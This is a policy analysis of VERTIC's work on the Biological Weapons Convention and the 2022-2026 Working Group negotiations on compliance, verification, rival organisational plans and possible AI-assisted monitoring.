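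In 2004 VERTIC wrote reports for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, an independent international panel under the former UN inspector Hans Blix. In them it proposed what MacFaul calls a modular approach, in which states would improve implementation and verification through separate measures instead of one comprehensive protocol. MacFaul does not list the modules, but he mentions recommendations on mechanisms to strengthen national legislation and on the status of verification, so VERTIC was still pursuing verification when it turned to national laws.

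The events of 2001 show why this approach is attractive. The protocol was a package, so a dispute over export controls could hold up everything else, including investigations. With separate measures, states that disagreed about inspections could still agree on legal help or better reporting, and those that wanted to go further could keep working on the harder parts.

But the package was also a bargain between states that wanted scientific cooperation and states that wanted measures on compliance. If one side gets what it wants first, it has less reason to accept the rest. States are also likely to agree first on the least intrusive measures, such as laws and training, and leave inspections for later. Negotiators were still linking parts of the package in February 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), they wrote the proposals on scientific advice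 and on cooperation to mirror each other because some delegates thought the two needed equal prominence.

Others have since made similar proposals. *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, from BWPP, a network of non-governmental organisations to which VERTIC belonged, recommended a modular approach until governments resolved their political differences. The approach included continued work on verification, and the paper warned against dismissing verification outright. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) also favours gradual steps to improve compliance monitoring.

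NTI's *Creating a Verification Protocol* (2022) goes further and redefines verification as a continuing assessment of whether a state intends to comply. Its proposed system would reward cooperation so well that only bad intentions could explain a refusal. That would be hard to achieve, because a government or company may also refuse in order to protect biodefence work or trade secrets, as the American objections and Pfizer's reluctance showed. Unless the rewards outweighed these concerns, other states could easily mistake such a refusal for a sign of bad intentions.

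### Investigating an alleged attack

VERTIC's other large field of work since the 2010s has been the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the United Nations procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The mechanism has no permanent inspectorate. Governments nominate experts to a roster, from which the United Nations can assemble a team and send it out under agreed guidelines. Teams went to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in the early 1990s and to Syria in 2013. None of these missions concerned biological weapons, so the mechanism has not yet been used for the kind of investigation VERTIC has been helping to prepare.

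In 2019 VERTIC ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. It brought together people who had led national and international investigations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, along with humanitarian organisations. VERTIC wrote the scenario to examine how a United Nations team could work alongside local police and health authorities responding to the same emergency. These groups can easily get in one another's way, because doctors want to treat patients and disinfect rooms while investigators need samples and undisturbed evidence. VERTIC also reviewed the Syrian mission, the American anthrax letters of 2001 and experience with digital forensics.

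MacFaul explains the purpose of the exercise but not what the participants concluded. The exercise also seems to rely on the authorities cooperating with the investigators. It would be a much harder test if the government had carried out the attack itself.

VERTIC later worked on the practical side of a mission. It held workshops in Central Asia and Latin America in 2021. In 2022 and 2023 it compiled a list of equipment, skills and other resources that international organisations could lend to a team. It also worked with the United Nations on training in interview techniques, and by 2025 it was studying how a team should manage its information in the field. Such preparation could save days after an attack, when samples decay and memories fade. It might also deter a government that expected a competent team to arrive.

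But the mechanism starts with an allegation that someone has used a weapon. It gives investigators no general right to look for secret production or stockpiles beforehand, although the BWC bans both. The draft protocol would have allowed facility investigations for that purpose, and VERTIC's work on the mechanism could not replace them.

### Assurance or distraction

The cattle-vaccine plant with the oversized fermenters would not appear on Form G of the yearly reports, which covers vaccines for people. Russia has proposed adding plants that make animal vaccines, but members have not agreed to this. A good national law could make it easier to detect an employee stealing cultures from the plant, and possible to prosecute the thief, but it would not help if the government itself were growing anthrax for weapons. The Secretary-General's Mechanism could be used only after somebody alleged an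 attack. Until then, a suspicious neighbouring country could consult the government or complain to the Security Council, as it could in 1975.

Supporters of such partial measures did not necessarily expect them to catch a government like that. Sims (2003), a British scholar of the treaty, argued that while outside pressures blocked stronger compliance measures, states should at least complete the actions they had already agreed on. Doing so would show commitment, stop the treaty from "going backwards" and leave members better prepared when conditions improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes that collecting data for a yearly report also makes ministries talk to each other and can show a government where its controls are weak. Any future inspectorate would depend on officials who know which laboratories their country has.

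Critics fear that modest steps take the place of ambitious ones. Some BWC members regard voluntary transparency measures as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to try out ideas for it. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy complained that the 2003 meetings had concentrated on passing laws without seriously considering what makes implementation effective. A government can also cite its laws and reports when others ask about its compliance.

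The evidence for this fear is mixed. The protocol talks ended because of the American refusal, not because of national laws or yearly reports. In 2022, after years of such modest work, members put compliance and verification back on their agenda. That does not prove that the modest work helped, but it suggests that the work had not removed the demand for verification.

VERTIC's own priorities did change. MacFaul describes the 2000s as the period when hopes for verification faded and legal assistance began, and he writes that VERTIC has only recently "reengaged" with monitoring. Funding probably encouraged the change. Governments, including the US government, helped pay for the legal programme, and a project to help a ministry draft a law was easier to fund than research on inspections that no one was negotiating.

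VERTIC's texts nevertheless present the measures as supplements to verification. *Building Trust Through Verification* gives VERTIC's mission as supporting the "development, implementation and verification" of international agreements, listing verification as a separate task. MacFaul's signed history describes VERTIC's work as helping to fill gaps in the treaty, and still counts the lack of agreed measures for monitoring and verifying compliance among the treaty's weaknesses. He is proud of the laws and the training but does not claim they have made inspectors unnecessary.

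## VERTIC's return to monitoring and the present negotiations

### Scenarios of a secret programme

VERTIC is running a project to assess different options for monitoring compliance with the BWC. Larry MacFaul, its executive director, briefly describes the method in his history of VERTIC's work on the convention. Researchers write hypothetical scenarios in which someone makes biological weapons, then identify "observables relating to capabilities", meaning signs that monitors could look for. The project also led to a joint article on AI and bioweapons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 2024.

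Suppose a government hides a small weapons programme inside a civilian research institute. The programme needs money, specialists, equipment and secrecy, and each of these may leave a trace. The institute's budget may grow with no new products to explain it, its scientists may stop publishing, and it may buy equipment through a middleman. An analyst asks who could see each sign. Customs records might show the purchase, and a database of scientific papers might show that the scientists had stopped publishing. Other signs would be visible only to someone inside the building. The analyst also has to ask how often the same sign appears at legitimate sites, since companies also keep quiet about unpatented work.

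The VEREX experts started from a list of measures and assessed what each could do, whereas VERTIC starts from scenarios. This makes it easier to see which measures would have detected a programme and which kinds of programme would escape them all. MacFaul reports no findings, so it is too early to say whether VERTIC's scenarios have shown this.

Much depends on which scenarios the researchers choose. Jean Pascal Zanders, an outside contributor to the same issue of *Trust & Verify*, writes that the treaty lacks the verification machinery to give members as much confidence as possible in one another's compliance. He also asks what kind of biological warfare governments now expect. It might still be the mass attack of Cold War planning, or it might be an assassination or the sabotage of a laboratory that holds dangerous germs. Zanders thinks the answers may help shape both the verification system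 and the organisation that runs it. A programme meant to kill one person would show few of the signs of a Soviet-style factory, so monitors who had studied only such factories would probably miss it.

### The Working Group's mandate and the three camps

BWC members had meanwhile begun to discuss verification again. Their review conference in 2022 set up a Working Group, open to all of them, to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures". Compliance and verification was one of its seven topics, which also included scientific cooperation, national laws and the yearly reports. The group was given 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025. It works by consensus and can only make recommendations, leaving decisions to the next review conference in 2027 or to an earlier special conference. Its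 mandate left the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate unchanged, so governments that wanted to resume the old protocol talks could take part without giving up that option.

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) describes three approaches among the members. China, Iran and Russia want a single legally binding treaty, much like the one that failed in 2001. A varied group of pragmatists, many of whom also favour binding rules, will consider other routes. A third camp, mainly Britain, the United States and the European Union, does not accept that a single binding instrument is the only way forward and prefers to build on what exists.

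Russia has revived its proposals from the 1990s for agreed definitions, lists of germs and equipment, and quantitative accounting of materials. Littlewood and Lentzos reject quantitative accounting outright, because the Convention's ban depends on purpose, not amounts.

The European Union could accept national declarations consistent with the present yearly reports, and special inspections when there are serious suspicions. It wants strong links between those inspections and the Secretary-General's Mechanism, though these may be difficult to establish. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries called on the Secretary-General to review that mechanism, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

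India suggested in August 2026 that any verification arrangement should apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". This could be a problem for any system that chooses its targets based on suspicion.

The American position is less clear. Early in the talks the United States suggested considering whether to make some of the yearly reports legally binding declarations. It also saw a need for a way to investigate suspected violations. CBW Events reports that in February 2026 the United States proposed that talks on verification concentrate on the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected. Some wanted verification to cover the promise of scientific cooperation as well, while others pointed out that the treaty also bans other things, such as transfers. In August the United States also raised questions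 about the phrase "legally-binding". Guthrie had already noticed in December 2025 that domestic political change was affecting American positions. In 2022 the United States had argued for endorsing a set of guidelines for scientists, named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, but it would no longer endorse them on their own.

By February 2026 there was a clear consensus among members that the 2027 conference should create another working group, on compliance and verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chairman issued that October, proposes that the new group consider mandatory declarations, monitoring with and without site visits, and ways to investigate suspected breaches quickly. Governments could try out measures with industry and send the group the results, much as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands did for VEREX.

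Under that draft, the new group would also decide by consensus, and it would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Unless members called a special conference sooner, they would not receive even recommendations on what might replace the protocol until more than 30 years after it failed.

### Rival plans for an organisation

Some governments have already proposed an organisation to do this work. Eliza Walsh, a legal officer at VERTIC, compared their plans in the July 2025 issue of *Trust & Verify*, drawing mostly on papers and statements from the previous December.

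| State or group | What it proposed or said |
|---|---|
| United States, with ten co-sponsors | An organisation with a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat. It would manage yearly submissions, support national laws and cooperation, make familiarisation visits and investigate alleged use. |
| Kazakhstan | An International Agency for Biological Security with a similar structure, to run whatever mechanisms members agree on |
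| Russia | Support for Kazakhstan's plan if the agency reports to the UN Security Council |
| Iran | No replacement for the present support unit until members conclude a binding protocol, and no dependence on the Security Council |
| European Union | Reservations about Kazakhstan's plan; the American one useful but in need of discussion; decide the tasks first and the structure afterwards |
| Africa Group | An agency for cooperation, with a separate standby roster of experts for tasks such as verification |

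The American plan looks much like the organisation the United States rejected in 2001, including the executive council, but with much weaker powers. Littlewood and Lentzos describe the visits as familiarisation visits to maximum-containment laboratories, which would exclude an ordinary vaccine plant. Walsh lists investigations of alleged use but not of suspected secret production, which was the hardest case in the protocol talks.

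The dispute over the Security Council is about who could block a finding. Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France each have a veto there, so an agency that reported to the Council could have trouble getting it to act against any of them. Russia and Iran disagree with each other on this point, although CBW Events names them as the two delegations objecting to the general direction of the talks.

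Walsh considers the return of the subject a positive sign, but says the models need more discussion. The chairman's October 2025 draft postpones the choice between them by having members "continue to explore and develop options" for an organisation. The support unit would grow from four staff to seven, compared with the about 250 that the protocol's organisation would have had.

### Two mechanisms and an unfinished bargain

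The most advanced proposals concern two smaller bodies. One would review developments in science and technology and advise members on them. By August 2026 delegates had agreed that it would report every year and compile its findings for each five-yearly review conference. It could also set up temporary groups on particular subjects. It could help with verification by examining whether a new monitoring technique works before governments argue about adopting it.

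The other mechanism would support scientific cooperation. Under plans from 2024, a steering group of up to 21 states would oversee projects, a voluntary fund would support them, and most recipients would pay 15% of the cost. This offer to developing countries is more definite than earlier general promises, but it depends on donors. In August 2026 the United States objected to contributions from anyone other than member states. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute separately if the European Union could not pay in.

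In late 2024 Littlewood and Lentzos thought the group might be able to recommend at least the two mechanisms early in 2025. It didn't, for reasons that have little to do with the mechanisms' design. Delegates treat the two as a pair, so trouble with one delays the other. They also disagree about whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus, and about how much the annual meetings of members may decide. The old dispute over export controls continues, as does one over sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the issues still deeply contested after the August session.

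By the end of that session delegates had accepted 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. But they accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later agree on the whole report, and if they do not, no government is bound by any of it. On the first day of the session, several delegations had reopened wording they had settled in informal talks, which visibly frustrated the chairman.

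CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one the process risked "imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to move the work to another forum. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Moving the work there would avoid the quarrel over cooperation, because the Geneva Protocol has no equivalent provision on it. But that treaty covers only use, so it would be an odd place for efforts to find secret production.

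The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers". According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026), he warned that AI could dramatically increase the danger.

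### AI and the American objection

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC and would pioneer an AI verification system. He did not explain what information the system would use or who would run it. The chairman's draft appeared about a week later. Its section on verification does not mention AI, though the proposed new group would consider scientific developments that make new measures possible.

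An AI system could do much of the reading that nobody does now, comparing yearly reports with satellite images and with scientific papers and trade records in many languages. VERTIC's scenarios could supply the signs to look for. Together they might address part of Donald Mahley's case against the protocol, which was that inspectors would visit a nearly random sample of a vast number of harmless sites.

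Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose there are 10,000 legitimate facilities and one that secretly makes weapons, and inspectors make 120 visits a year, the draft protocol's maximum. If they choose facilities at random, they have about a 1% chance of reaching the weapons site in a given year. If analysts found a sign that appears at 90% of weapons sites but only 5% of legitimate ones, they would flag about 500 legitimate facilities and probably the weapons site. Visiting only flagged sites would raise the inspectors' chance to about 22%.

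A second sign, equally good and independent of the first, would leave about 25 innocent sites on the list. Inspectors could visit every site on the list within the year, and the chance of reaching the weapons site would be 81%. But real signs are rarely independent. A lawful biodefence laboratory may show several at once, such as secrecy, heavy security and few publications. A government that knows which signs the monitors use can also try to avoid them. The calculation also assumes that the analysts know about the facility where the weapons work takes place.

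Inspectors who reach the right site must still distinguish weapons work from legitimate work, and Mahley also argued that the two look alike. Better software does not remove that difficulty, because VERTIC's observables concern capabilities and not the purposes that the treaty bans. The visitors to the Soviet institutes knew where to look and still found no conclusive proof.

His point about secrets could become harder to answer, because software that combines harmless facts well might also expose a trade secret, or a gap in a country's biodefences, that no single document reveals. Remote monitoring does spare a company an unwanted visit, at least until the system flags its plant.

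Fairness is another difficulty. Open countries publish more papers, company accounts and government budgets than closed ones, so a system that relies on public data would reveal far more about Britain or India than about North Korea. Treating missing data as suspicious would also flag poor countries that lack the staff to file reports. Members would want to check how the system produced an accusation, but a government that had supplied secret intelligence might refuse to let them. Such a system probably could not meet India's demand for equal treatment unless members shared control of it and agreed on what information it used.

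So the new methods weaken Mahley's argument about random visits but leave his argument about dual use largely intact. They would be most useful to inspectors with a right to enter a suspected site and question its staff. The protocol would have provided for such investigations, with limits on access, but the American plan of 2024 apparently would not. The chairman's draft would leave the question to the next working group.
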